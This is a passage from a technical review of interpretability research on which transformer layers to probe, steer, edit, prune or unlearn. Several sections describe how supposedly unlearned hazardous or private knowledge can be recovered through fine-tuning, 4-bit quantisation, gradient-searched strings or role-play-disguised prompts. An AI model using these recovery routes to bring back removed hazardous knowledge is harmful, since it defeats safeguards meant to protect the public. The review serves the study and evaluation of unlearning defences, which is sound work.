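On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a leading method that trains a model to avoid the forget set's answers, was almost no better than chance at targeting the right weights. It scored 0.515, while OracleGrad, a simple method for which Boglioni and colleagues specified the weights in advance, scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO made the model forget nearly as well as OracleGrad did. If forgetting is judged by outputs alone, this result agrees with Lee and colleagues that a model can appear to forget without much change to the weights that learned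 the material.

The two methods gave different results after more training. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions about other people, prompted it 200 times, and counted how many of the 100 people it was meant to forget had a detail exposed at least once. OracleGrad leaked the fewest email addresses in both models. SimNPO leaked more, while MemFlex and AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME and MEMIT, leaked many.

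This is the best evidence so far that location matters for unlearning, but it has limits. OracleGrad and SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences, even though only OracleGrad was given the information's location. After unlearning with MemFlex, which located the information poorly, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. OracleGrad and SimNPO also differ in their training objectives, not only in the weights they change. Applying OracleGrad's objective to an equally large set of random weights would isolate the benefit of knowing the location.

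The design also favours the oracle because it kept the forget and retain groups in separate weights, which an ordinary training run wouldn't do. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that storage in real models may not be very localised. The chosen weights were scattered through the layers, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, so the benefit came from finding the right weights rather than the right depth.

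### Choosing layers that are cheap to change

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) also supports localisation, and proposes that understanding which components produce a piece of knowledge can make unlearning more robust. Changing the part that supplies a fact leaves less for later fine-tuning to recover. If training changes only the part that turns the fact into words, the fact is still in the model, and a small change further on may be enough for the model to express it again.

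Localisation might help for a different reason as well. Some layers may be good targets because changing them does little harm to anything else, whether or not they store the unwanted knowledge. FOM-UL, the method that Ranjan and colleagues developed, looks for such layers. It gives each layer the score

score = ‖gradient of the forget loss‖ / (‖gradient of the retain loss‖ + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a layer's forget gradient has length 4 and its retain gradient has length 8, it scores 0.5. A layer with lengths of 3 and 1 scores 3 and is the better target, even though its forget gradient is smaller. FOM-UL starts with the few highest-scoring layers and adds another only if the model still reproduces too much of the forget set.

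Ranjan and colleagues report that changing these layers balances forgetting and retention better than changing only early layers or changing many more. They also argue that making larger changes to fewer layers should help unlearning survive quantisation, since larger changes are less likely to be lost in rounding. As a check, the table uses their results for Llama 3.2 1B to show how much of the forget set the model still reproduces, on a scale from 0 to 10.

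| Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 4.24 | 5.32 | 5.94 |
| LUNAR | 1.28 | 3.14 | 3.88 |
| SURE + NPO | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| FOM-UL | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 |

The model scored 5.80 before unlearning, so 4-bit quantisation reversed all the unlearning from gradient ascent. FOM-UL held up far better than gradient ascent, and better than LUNAR, which redirects activations. But it only tied with SURE + NPO, which also changes few weights. FOM-UL had a clear lead over that method at full precision, but its score nearly doubled at 4-bit. Restricting the changes to selected weights seems to help, but these figures are no evidence that selecting whole layers by gradient protects unlearning better than SURE does. FOM-UL did keep somewhat more of the retained knowledge at 4-bit (2.04 against 1.80, compared with 2.90 before unlearning).

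### Telling hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

A model that does no better than guessing on hazardous questions may have lost the knowledge or may only fail to express it. Fine-tuning is the most direct way to find out. Any model will learn the forgotten facts if it is trained on them, so it is more informative to train on other facts, as Boglioni and colleagues did, or on some of the forgotten facts while testing the rest. The test also needs a control, which is a model that never saw the material and gets the same training. If the unlearned model recovers facts that the control can't produce, they must have survived somewhere in its weights.

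Resistance to adversarial prompts is weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed. RMU withstands an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of characters that makes the model answer. Dang and colleagues attribute this to RMU sending all hazardous text to nearly the same vector, so changing a character hardly affects the output and the attacker learns almost nothing from the gradients. That would protect the model from this attack even if later layers kept every fact. Someone who can change the weights, or add a vector after layer 7, faces a different obstacle.

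The kind of intervention also affects how easily prompts can bypass it. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features doesn't change the model's weights. Wang and colleagues compared steering with a method of their own that does, using cybersecurity questions disguised with role-play and similar tricks. The model's accuracy on these questions was 13.59% lower with their method than with steering, but only 2.83% lower than with RMU.

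Probes have a similar weakness. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that linear probes could not recover hazardous knowledge from the unlearned model's activations. As with linear erasure, a nonlinear probe might still recover it. Linear probes also do not test for knowledge in weights that the scrambled activations no longer reach.

Looking at the weights directly avoids that problem. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identified vectors in the weights of two language models that each encode a particular concept, and checked how unlearning changed them. Existing methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect while the model ran. Ablating the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. The test covers hundreds of concepts, but only ones already matched to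 a vector, so it could miss knowledge spread over many weights.

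## Why do the methods disagree about depth?

Probing, patching, steering, editing and unlearning have often identified different depths, usually in different models. The methods still disagree when researchers compare them within one model, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Some of it reflects real differences between the operations, but much of the rest comes from how experimenters set up a sweep, especially how large a change they make at each layer.

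### Patching, ROME and fine-tuning in one model

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) compared three methods on a transformer with only six layers and 31 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on invented facts. Each fact linked a subject to an object through a relationship. In the main dataset, they gave each of 120,000 subjects a random object from 400 possibilities for each of six relationships. The model learned about 95% of these facts. Because Iofinova and Alistarh had generated all the training data, they could measure directly how an edit affected the other facts.

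| Method | Where it worked best |
|---|---|
| Patching MLPs at the subject's token | Layer 1 |
| Patching MLPs at the end of the prompt | Layers 2–6 |
| ROME, changing one fact | Layer 1 |
| Fine-tuning, changing one fact | No strong preference |
| Fine-tuning, changing ten facts | Layer 1 or layer 6, judged by how well other facts survived |

Patching and ROME agree on layer 1, probably because both act at the subject's token, which stops mattering once attention has copied its information to later tokens. Fine-tuning changes what a layer does at every token, including the last, so fine-tuning layer 6 can still change the answer. The agreement between patching and ROME is therefore weak evidence that layer 1 stores the facts. It also comes from averages over many facts. The patching curves looked nearly the same for all six relationships, so someone couldn't use them to choose a layer for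 a particular kind of fact.

The best layer for fine-tuning depended on what counted as success. Iofinova and Alistarh trained another model on data in which one relationship completely determined a second, so changing the first fact should change the second. Making that change by fine-tuning the last layer's MLP, which had protected unrelated facts well, tended to leave the second fact unchanged. Edits meant to carry over to related facts may therefore need a different layer from edits meant to leave everything else alone.

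### Reading and steering

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used the same vector for reading and for steering. They took models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes, and ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text. They then averaged the differences between the two models' activations at the first five tokens over 10,000 texts.

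To read a difference, they translated it into tokens and counted how many of the top 20 related to the training subject. To steer with it, they added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations and measured how closely the resulting text resembled the training data. They compared four depths (25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B. The tokens became clearer towards the output, but steering worked best at the middle layer.

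The reading method probably favours late layers, because one of its tools, the logit lens, multiplies a vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. A difference taken after the last layer is already in the right form for this matrix, while an earlier one may need more processing before the matrix can turn it into meaningful scores. The decline in steering is harder to attribute to a badly chosen vector length, because the procedure searches for the largest multiple of the vector that keeps the text coherent. But with only four depths tested, the steering peak could lie anywhere between 25% and 75%.

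Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a finer sweep of ten depths in each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B). They scored probes by AUROC, the same ranking measure as the AUC used for membership-inference attacks, where guessing scores 0.5. From three-eighths of the depth upwards, AUROC stayed between 0.937 and 0.971 for truthfulness, between 0.955 and 0.980 for sentiment, and between 0.911 and 0.948 for whether the model could answer a question. Across these depths, it varied by less than 0.03 for any one model and concept.

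Steering varied far more. The next table gives results for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, in that order. The truthfulness score is the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one. The sentiment score is the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words, so the two columns use different units.

| Relative depth | Probe, truthfulness | Steering, truthfulness | Steering, sentiment |
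|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.886, 0.874, 0.821 | −0.02, 0.06, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.04, 0.00 |
| 0.31 | 0.946, 0.932, 0.927 | 0.46, 0.27, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.36, 0.25 |
| 0.44 | 0.960, 0.961, 0.968 | 0.33, 0.60, 0.56 | 0.85, 0.59, 0.73 |
| 0.63 | 0.948, 0.961, 0.959 | 0.07, 0.12, 0.05 | 1.10, 1.04, 0.77 |
| 0.88 | 0.937, 0.945, 0.949 | 0.01, 0.14, 0.03 | 1.14, 1.36, 0.56 |

In Llama, the probe for truthfulness was almost as good at a depth of 0.88 as at 0.31, but steering was about 40 times weaker at 0.88. A good probe score therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will work. The layer with the best probe score was still a reasonable choice in these models, since steering there gave 68% to 94% of the largest effect in the sweep, depending on the model and concept.

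In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared where emotions are best recognised and best steered in three models that process text, sound and images. The layer where a probe best recognised emotions ranged from 29% to 100% of the way through the model, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. They report that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, steering towards joy was about 26 times as effective in the middle-to-late layers as at the probe's best layer.

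That ratio compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Adding vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 raised a classifier's probability of joy by 0.549, while adding one at layer 27 alone raised it by 0.021. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152. With 30 prompts, the 95% intervals for both single-layer results included zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layer could process the vector. If their probe curves were as flat as those of Sadeghi and Becker, small random differences could have scattered the peaks widely.

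The methods can also disagree about the best direction. In the earlier example with activations (p + s, s), adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), changes both p and s, while adding the average difference, which points along (1, 0), changes only p. At a depth of 0.44, Sadeghi and Becker compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. A direction close to the best probe moved truthfulness only 21% to 64% as much as the average difference. In Gemma, the average difference steered well even though it was a poor probe for truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.596.

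### The size of the change

Adding a vector of the same length at every layer can make late layers look harder to steer than they are, because activations there are usually longer. Most current models rescale each layer's input, so the vector's length relative to the activation matters more than its length alone. A vector of length 10 is half as long as an activation of length 20, but only about 5% as long as one of length 188. Added at right angles, it turns the shorter activation by 27 degrees and the longer one by 3.

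In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) multiplied the directions of sparse-autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models by coefficients of up to 20. For each feature, they recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points. In the 9-billion-parameter model, 3% of features never produced that increase at layer 20 (a relative depth of 0.48), compared with 46% at layer 36 (0.86). In the 2-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 12% at layer 20 (0.77) to 27% at layer 22 (0.85).

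Many features near the output evidently need larger coefficients, but the experiment doesn't show how much larger. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the average coefficient for features that reached the target rose only slightly, from 4.25 at layer 20 to 4.83 at layer 36. The other features needed a coefficient above 20, if they could reach the target at all.

Activation length may not explain why steering at layer 24 of the smaller model made the text break down. Khan and colleagues attribute the breakdown to a rise in activation length from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, which they say made the same coefficients push about 2.5 times as hard. That would follow if the added vector grew with the activation, but their formula adds a vector of fixed length. In that case, the push would have been about 2.5 times weaker relative to the activation, and something else must have caused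 the breakdown.

The usual correction is to make the vector a fixed fraction a of the activation's length:

x′ = x + a‖x‖u,

where u has length 1. With a = 0.05, this adds a vector of length 1 to an activation of length 20 and one of length 9.4 to an activation of length 188. Compared with a fixed length, it strengthens steering in the late layers, much as a target scaled to activation length let RMU work at later layers.

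Sadeghi and Becker scaled their vectors this way, and the effect of steering for truthfulness still almost disappeared in the late layers of Llama and Gemma, so relatively small vectors can't explain the decline. In Llama, the same 10% push changed predictions on unrelated sentences about 15 times as much at layer 28 as at layer 4, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Steering in the late layers therefore affected truthfulness less despite disturbing the model more, which makes the decline more convincing.

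The right size of push, as a fraction of the activation's length, also differs between models. At the main layer, activations had a length of about 40,000 in Gemma 3, compared with about 10 in Llama and 40 in Qwen. Sadeghi and Becker had to cut Gemma's push from 10% to 1% of the activation's length to get a similar disturbance. This may be because much of the length lies in directions that matter little to later layers, so a push of 10% of the total length is a very large change in the directions that do matter.

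An experimenter could instead adjust the vector at each layer until it disturbs unrelated text by the same amount. This is probably a fairer comparison, although a vector that barely affects encyclopedia sentences could still badly disrupt maths or code. Neither correction accounts for what happens after the vector is added. If the stream grows from length 20 to length 188, a vector of length 10 falls from 50% of the stream's length to about 5%, unless later layers amplify it.

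*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that steering vectors in a Qwen and a Llama model were much longer than the changes the models make to their activations by themselves. Steering at this natural scale had almost no effect. Replacing the activation at one layer with the natural activation for the target answer also had almost no effect.

Full-length vectors did have an effect, but in Qwen the effect was not specific to the target task. The vector for that task scored 0.54, while three other meaningful directions of the same length, including one for a different task, scored 0.61 to 0.67. A random direction scored 0.18. Patching and steering can therefore disagree at the same layer simply because the steering vector is much larger. A steering peak may also show where a model is sensitive to large changes in general, which a comparison with only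 random directions may not reveal.

### How many layers remain

Later layers can carry an intervention forward, weaken it or add back what it removed. The same paper found that patching the target activation through all later layers, instead of at one, made both models choose the target answer on every prompt. This is probably because, after a patch at only one layer, later layers can still bring back the original information from other tokens.

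The effect of a steering vector can fade in a similar way. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering a model with the direction read by a linear probe. Steering at a single layer changed the probe's reading there, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When a range of layers was steered, the effect reached the output.

The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, in which later layers cancel the vector. But the vector could also become small relative to the growing residual stream, or move into directions that the later probes don't measure. To tell these apart, one could record what each layer adds along the steered direction, with and without the vector. If later layers cancel the vector, adding it should shift their contributions in the opposite direction.

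Having more layers left is therefore not always an advantage, which fits the clearer recoveries that McKenzie and colleagues saw when they steered earlier.

### Which tokens change, and what replaces them

The choice of tokens can move a depth curve by many layers. Rajaram and colleagues found that steering a vision-language model's image tokens had a weaker effect at deeper layers, and their explanation was that the model had stopped using those tokens. However, they added vectors of the same size at every layer, so growth of the residual stream could also have caused the weaker effect. Their zeroing experiment is better evidence for their explanation, because zeroing removes a token's activation completely, whatever its size.

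Probe scores also depend on the choice of tokens. Sadeghi and Becker normally apply their probe direction to the last token of each text. When they instead applied the same direction to every token and kept the highest score, AUROC for truthfulness fell by 0.05 to 0.10, which is more than the difference between any two layers in the upper five-eighths of their models. Two probe sweeps could easily give different best layers if one used the last token and the other used the whole text.

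The choice of replacement value in ablation can change how the measured effect varies with depth. Suppose that an early layer's contribution has an average part of length 5 and an input-specific part of length 3, at right angles to each other. In a late layer, the average part has length 50 and the input-specific part still has length 3. Mean ablation removes only the input-specific part, so it removes a vector of length 3 in both layers. Zero ablation removes the whole contribution, which has length about 6 in the early layer and about 50 in the late one. The effect of zero ablation could therefore rise sharply with depth even though the amount of input-specific information stays the same.

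Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned models' activations with the original models' values only along the direction of the average difference. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data. In Qwen and Llama, it also made them better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the direction reflected overfitting.

In Gemma 3 1B, substituting the original model's values along unrelated directions also did noticeable harm, probably because fine-tuning had changed the activations so much. A replacement taken from another model can therefore cause damage unrelated to the targeted information. Minder and colleagues could detect this because their control directions were differences between real activations. Random directions might have had little effect because the model doesn't use them.

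### What the score can detect

Truthfulness and sentiment gave different steering curves, even though the models, layers and relative vector lengths were the same. The way each property was scored may explain part of the difference, though Sadeghi and Becker did not test this. For sentiment, they compared the probabilities of eight positive and eight negative words immediately after "Overall, the experience was". A vector added near the output can directly raise the probability of a word such as "great". No fixed list of words makes an answer true, so steering towards truth probably has to happen early enough to affect how the model evaluates each answer.

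A score based on written text can miss an effect for other reasons. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This search found 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. At a coefficient of 20, it agreed with the judge on half of the outputs, partly because broken, repetitive text contains no such phrases. Some features near the output that seemed impossible to steer may have caused refusals that the search missed, or made the model incoherent before they could cause a refusal.

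A change in a logit may also be too small to alter the chosen word. The effect of the same change to the activations can therefore peak at different layers, depending on whether the experimenter measures it with a probe, a logit or generated text.

### A checklist for reading a depth curve

1. What was the operation, and does success mean that the output changed or that it stayed the same?
2. How large was the change at each layer, both relative to the activation and in its effect on unrelated text?
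3. Did the experimenter change one layer at a time or several, and use the same vector throughout or a new one for each layer?
4. Which tokens did the experimenter change or read, and had the information already moved elsewhere?
5. If something was removed, what took its place?
6. Could a broken model get a good score, or a successful change go unnoticed?
7. Is the peak clearly higher than its neighbours, and does the effect exceed that of other meaningful directions of the same size?
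8. Would the model's architecture force the curve up or down at either end, whatever the network had learned?

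## Does the best layer for one task or input serve another?

The best layer for one task may not be the best for another, and reusing it may give much worse results. The best layer can also change without reuse doing much harm. In factual editing, for example, the golden layers could move a long way between datasets with little loss of accuracy. It is therefore useful to measure how much performance drops when a layer is reused, as well as whether the best layer changes.

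### Deleting layers chosen on a different task

Depth pruning allows a direct test, because researchers can choose which layers to delete using one task and try the smaller model on another. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, did this with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They deleted seven or nine layers, did no fine-tuning afterwards, and scored possible deletions in two ways:

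- Perplexity scoring measures how well the pruned model predicts ordinary web text.
- Task-margin scoring measures how clearly the pruned model prefers right answers to wrong ones on commonsense questions.

They combined each score with seven search algorithms. The simplest, one-shot search, removes each layer on its own, records the damage, and deletes the layers whose removal did the least. Greedy search deletes one layer, rescores the rest and repeats. Beam search does the same while keeping the five most promising sets of deletions. The other four are a genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, constrained binary optimisation and a method called fast-block-select.

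Perplexity scoring mostly removed an unbroken run of mid-to-late layers, while task-margin scoring removed layers scattered through the network. The table shows the results of deleting seven layers chosen by one-shot search. Perplexity is averaged over three text collections, and accuracy over six multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would score about 38%.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Layers chosen by perplexity | Layers chosen by task margin |
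|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Perplexity | 10.2 | 19.4 | 40.8 |
| | Accuracy | 74.6% | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 10.3 | 21.0 | 166.3 |
| | Accuracy | 75.9% | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | Perplexity | 15.6 | 25.4 | 7,164.9 |
| | Accuracy | 74.1% | 58.9% | 55.4% |

Layer deletions chosen for text prediction also worked fairly well on commonsense questions, but deletions chosen on commonsense questions badly damaged text prediction. With deletions chosen for text prediction, the Llama models answered the questions only about three points less accurately than with deletions chosen on the questions themselves, and Qwen3 answered them more accurately. With deletions chosen on the questions, Qwen3 had a perplexity above 7,000 and could hardly predict text at all, although it still answered 55% of the questions correctly. Choosing deletions by multiple-choice accuracy can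 therefore ruin a model's predictions of ordinary text.

The figure for Qwen3 also depends on the search method. With the same task-margin score, removing the seven layers chosen by constrained binary optimisation gave a perplexity of 162. When nine layers were removed, perplexity ranged from 61 with Bayesian optimisation to 54,071 with one-shot search. Bayesian optimisation gave 28 when it used perplexity as the score, so the choice of score made only a twofold difference with this method.

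Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters more than the choice of search. Their perplexity results mostly support this, but their accuracy results don't, since changing the score moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points and changing the search moved it by up to 7.5. More elaborate searches gave modest improvements for the extra time they took. On Llama 3 8B with the task-margin score, one-shot search took nine minutes and led to 58.0% accuracy, while beam search took almost four hours and led to 60.1%.

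Kim and colleagues used the Jaccard index to check whether different searches chose the same layers. The index is the number of layers that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two sets of seven layers that share five score 5/9, or 0.56. Two random sets of seven from 32 layers would average about 0.12.

With perplexity scoring, the overlap index between the sets of layers found by different searches averaged 0.63 in the Llama models but only 0.36 in Qwen3, where no layer appeared in all seven sets. With task-margin scoring, it averaged 0.51 over the three models. So even for a fixed task, several quite different sets of layers may be removable. Kim and colleagues don't report the index between sets chosen by different scores, which would have measured how much the task changes the selection.

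Lower perplexity wasn't a reliable sign of higher accuracy. When the searches selected layers by perplexity, those that reached lower perplexity tended to give lower accuracy in five of six combinations of model and number of layers (median rank correlation −0.27). When they selected layers by the task-margin score, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy in all six (median 0.55). Each correlation is based on only seven searches, some of which selected identical layers, so these trends are rough.

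Kim and colleagues acknowledge two larger limits of the experiment. They used one random seed for each setting, and they changed the scoring objective and the data together, so the scattered deletions might come from using commonsense questions rather than from measuring margins. Calculating perplexity on the commonsense questions would help separate these two explanations.

### Knowledge in early layers, reasoning in late ones?

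In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored their answers to the same MMLU questions in three ways. Two methods compared the probabilities of given answers, and the third had the model write its answer. With the probability methods, performance fell mainly when one of the earliest layers was removed. When the model wrote its answer, removing middle and later layers also lowered performance substantially.

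They then tried other tasks. In the table, HellaSwag involves choosing a sensible ending to a passage, MathQA is a multiple-choice maths test, and key–value retrieval involves finding the value paired with a given key.

| Task and model | Scoring | Layers whose removal did most damage | Largest loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Early | About 30 points |
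| MathQA, Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | Early, with some losses in the middle | About 6 points |
| Key–value retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B | Probabilities | First few | About 80 points |
| Key–value retrieval, Llama 1 7B | Probabilities | First two, with smaller losses at layers 8 and 10 | About 60 points |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 8B | Written answer | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 | Over 50 points |

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mostly on shallow layers, while reasoning depends on middle and deep ones. But they scored the knowledge and retrieval tasks by comparing probabilities, and scored GSM8K, a reasoning benchmark, by written answers. Their MMLU experiment shows that switching from probabilities to written answers can shift the damage towards later layers on the same task. MathQA, which requires some reasoning but was scored by probabilities, showed no special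 dependence on late layers.

The GSM8K results aren't consistent about depth either. Song and colleagues found that the maths performance of Llama 3.1 8B was sensitive to middle and deep layers when the prompt included eight worked examples. When they instead prompted the same model to reason step by step, its performance was most sensitive to shallow and middle layers, and deeper layers played a stabilising role.

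Changing only the number of worked examples in the prompt made less difference. In Qwen3 8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 sharply reduced performance on GSM8K whether the prompt contained one example or four. But when Song and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B relevant facts along with science questions, removing a layer did less harm at almost every depth, especially in the middle and later layers. The importance of a layer can therefore depend on what else the prompt contains, even when the question is the same.

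In layer 35, the last in Qwen3 8B, removing any one of a few attention heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little or no effect. In Llama 1 7B, removing any single head at layer 8 lowered performance on key–value retrieval by no more than about 5 points. A layer can look important in a sweep whether its effect comes from a few heads or is spread over many.

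*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also places knowledge in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones, but based on similarity rather than removal. It uses centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure, to compare a model's activations when it answers quickly with those when it reasons first. The activations stay similar through the lower layers and diverge in the higher ones.

Activations that diverge in the higher layers don't show that those layers do the reasoning. A small difference introduced early stays in the residual stream and can grow as later layers process it, so the cause may lie much earlier. The paper also cites knowledge editing as support for placing knowledge in the lower layers, but successful edits are weak evidence about where a model stores a fact.

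Sorting tasks into knowledge and reasoning may be part of the problem. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which compares 16 models on 24 benchmarks, treats the two as ends of a continuum because most tasks need both. A chemistry question may require both a fact and a calculation, and we can't tell from a single accuracy score whether deleting a layer damaged recall of the fact or the calculation.

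### The best steering layer for four behaviours

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* that the best layer for steering varies with the behaviour. They tried to make three models write more positively, correct misconceptions instead of agreeing with them, respond respectfully to provocation, and refuse harmful requests.

They began with the usual average difference between paired examples, then kept only the part along "flat" directions. To find these, they calculated how sharply a model's loss curves as the steering vector changes. Along a direction with curvature λ, moving a distance t changes the loss by about ½λt² due to curvature. With t = 0.1, a curvature of 100 changes the loss by 0.5, and a curvature of 1 by only 0.005. Small changes along flat directions have more predictable effects because the curvature is low.

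Azizi and colleagues judged each layer by its anti-steer rate, the share of test prompts on which the steered model favoured a word associated with the opposite behaviour, averaged over ten steering strengths. A lower rate is better because it means steering fails less often. Most of the sweeps described earlier instead measured how far steering moves the model. The table gives the best layer for each behaviour, with its relative depth in brackets.

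| Behaviour | Qwen2.5 7B (28 layers) | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Mistral 7B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 (0.75) | 16 (0.50) | 15 (0.47) |
| Correcting misconceptions | 14 (0.50) | 14 (0.44) | 19 (0.59) |
| Respectful replies | 10 (0.36) | 20 (0.63) | 21 (0.66) |
| Refusing harmful requests | 20 (0.71) | 10 (0.31) | 8 (0.25) |

Azizi and colleagues tested only three layers for each behaviour, and often different ones, so the wide range of best layers within each model may partly reflect which layers they tried. For Mistral, they tried layers 8, 10 and 12 for refusal and layers 19, 20 and 21 for correcting misconceptions, so those two behaviours could not have shared a best layer. Positive sentiment and respectful replies give a fairer comparison in Mistral, because both had the same candidates, layers 8, 15 and 21. Layer 15 was best for positive sentiment and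 layer 21 for respectful replies.

Most of the published anti-steer rates seem to be misprints, so a reader can't tell whether the best layer in each case was far better than the other two or almost the same. In 10 of the 12 cases, the rate printed beside the layer equals the layer's relative depth as a percentage, so someone probably entered depths in place of rates. For example, the rate is 50% for layer 16 of 32 and 25% for layer 8 of 32.

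Some of the apparent effect of depth may also come from the steering vector. When Azizi and colleagues steered Llama towards refusal with the ordinary average-difference vector, its refusal rate fell from 62% to between 24% and 52%, depending on the layer. After they removed the most sharply curved directions from the vector, the rate rose to between 74% and 76%, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. The same correction raised Qwen's refusal rates too, but did not reduce the variation between layers.

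### One layer for dozens of datasets

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found far more stability. Their study covers 40 datasets of two-choice questions about behaviours and personas. They swept every layer, adding average-difference vectors with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded

logit of the answer showing the behaviour − logit of the other answer.

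They fitted a straight line to this difference as a function of the multiplier and called its slope "steerability". If the difference rises from −2 to 4 over the full range of multipliers, which spans 3 units, the slope is 6/3 = 2.

Within each model, the same layer was best for steering on many datasets. It was layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B (a relative depth of 0.41), layer 21 of 40 in Qwen1.5 14B (0.53), layer 30 of 80 in Llama 2 70B (0.38) and layer 14 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B (0.54). Tan and colleagues suspected that the datasets with the weakest steering might need a different layer, so they repeated the sweep on the worst ones in Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them.

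Although the best layer was stable, the effect of steering varied between inputs. Some moved strongly in the intended direction and others in the opposite one, and in several datasets nearly half went the wrong way. Part of this variation depended on whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B. Tan and colleagues chose the layer with the best average result, so some inputs might have responded better at another layer.

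Their result is stronger evidence than that of Azizi and colleagues, because they tested every layer and many more datasets. But in all of their datasets, the model picks one of two options, and the experimenters take the vector from the token that names the option. If a model turns its preferred option into a letter or a "yes" at a particular depth, every dataset could share a best layer for that reason alone. In Raj's sweeps, which also scored a choice between two answers, the best layer likewise varied by only a few layers within each model.

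Sadeghi and Becker found that the best depth shifted more between truthfulness and sentiment, which they scored on different kinds of output. The evidence therefore supports reusing a layer for a new behaviour in the same format more strongly than reusing it when moving from multiple-choice answers to free text. Testing the same behaviours in both formats at every layer would show how much of the stability comes from the format.

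### Predicting the layer from paired examples

A full sweep requires many steered runs, and choosing several layers at once requires far more. Some researchers therefore try to predict good layers from the paired examples they already use to build the steering vector.

LayerNavigator, a method from 2025, gives each layer the score

S = D + C.

The first term measures how well the two groups of examples separate along the steering direction:

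D = B / (B + W),

where B is the variation between the groups' averages and W is the variation within the groups. If B and W are equal, D is 0.5. If B is four times W, D is 0.8.

The second term, C, measures how closely the pairs' difference vectors align. It is the average cosine between each pair's vector and the mean of all the vectors. Suppose two pairs give (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their mean is (0.8, 0.4), and each has a cosine of 0.89 with it, so C is 0.89. LayerNavigator thus favours layers where the groups separate cleanly and most of the difference vectors point in a similar direction.

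*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) provides some independent support for both terms. It found that agreement between pairs and separation between groups both predicted how reliably steering worked. However, a measure that predicts which steering vectors work well may not predict the best layer for a given vector.

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, propose a score that rewards nearly the opposite property. Their method has four steps:

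1. Standardise each coordinate of the activations at a layer, so that large coordinates don't dominate.
2. Subtract the two activations in each pair, and treat each difference as a point in space.
3. Connect all the points with the shortest possible set of straight links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and add up the lengths of the links.
4. Steer at the layer or layers with the longest trees.

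For three points at 1, 2 and 4 on a line, the tree has length 1 + 2 = 3. If all three points move 10 units to the right, its length is still 3. Similarly, adding the same vector to every difference changes their average, which is the steering vector, but not the length of the tree. A layer where the average difference was zero would therefore have a steering vector of zero but could still get a high score.

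Standardisation makes this stranger, because separation between the groups lowers the score. If the ratio of separation to noise, ρ, is the same in every coordinate, standardisation divides the tree's length by √(1 + ρ), so a ratio of 3 halves the length.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that TopoSteer and the first term of LayerNavigator can rank layers in opposite orders. If the scatter within the groups grows by a factor s while their averages and the standardisation stay fixed, TopoSteer's tree becomes s times as long, but D falls to B / (B + s²W). With B and W equal, doubling the scatter doubles the tree's length and lowers D from 0.5 to 0.2. The proof doesn't show which method chooses better layers. A single average represents a tight cluster of differences better than a scattered one, so one might expect TopoSteer to rank the wrong layers highest, and evidence in its favour has to come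 from experiments.

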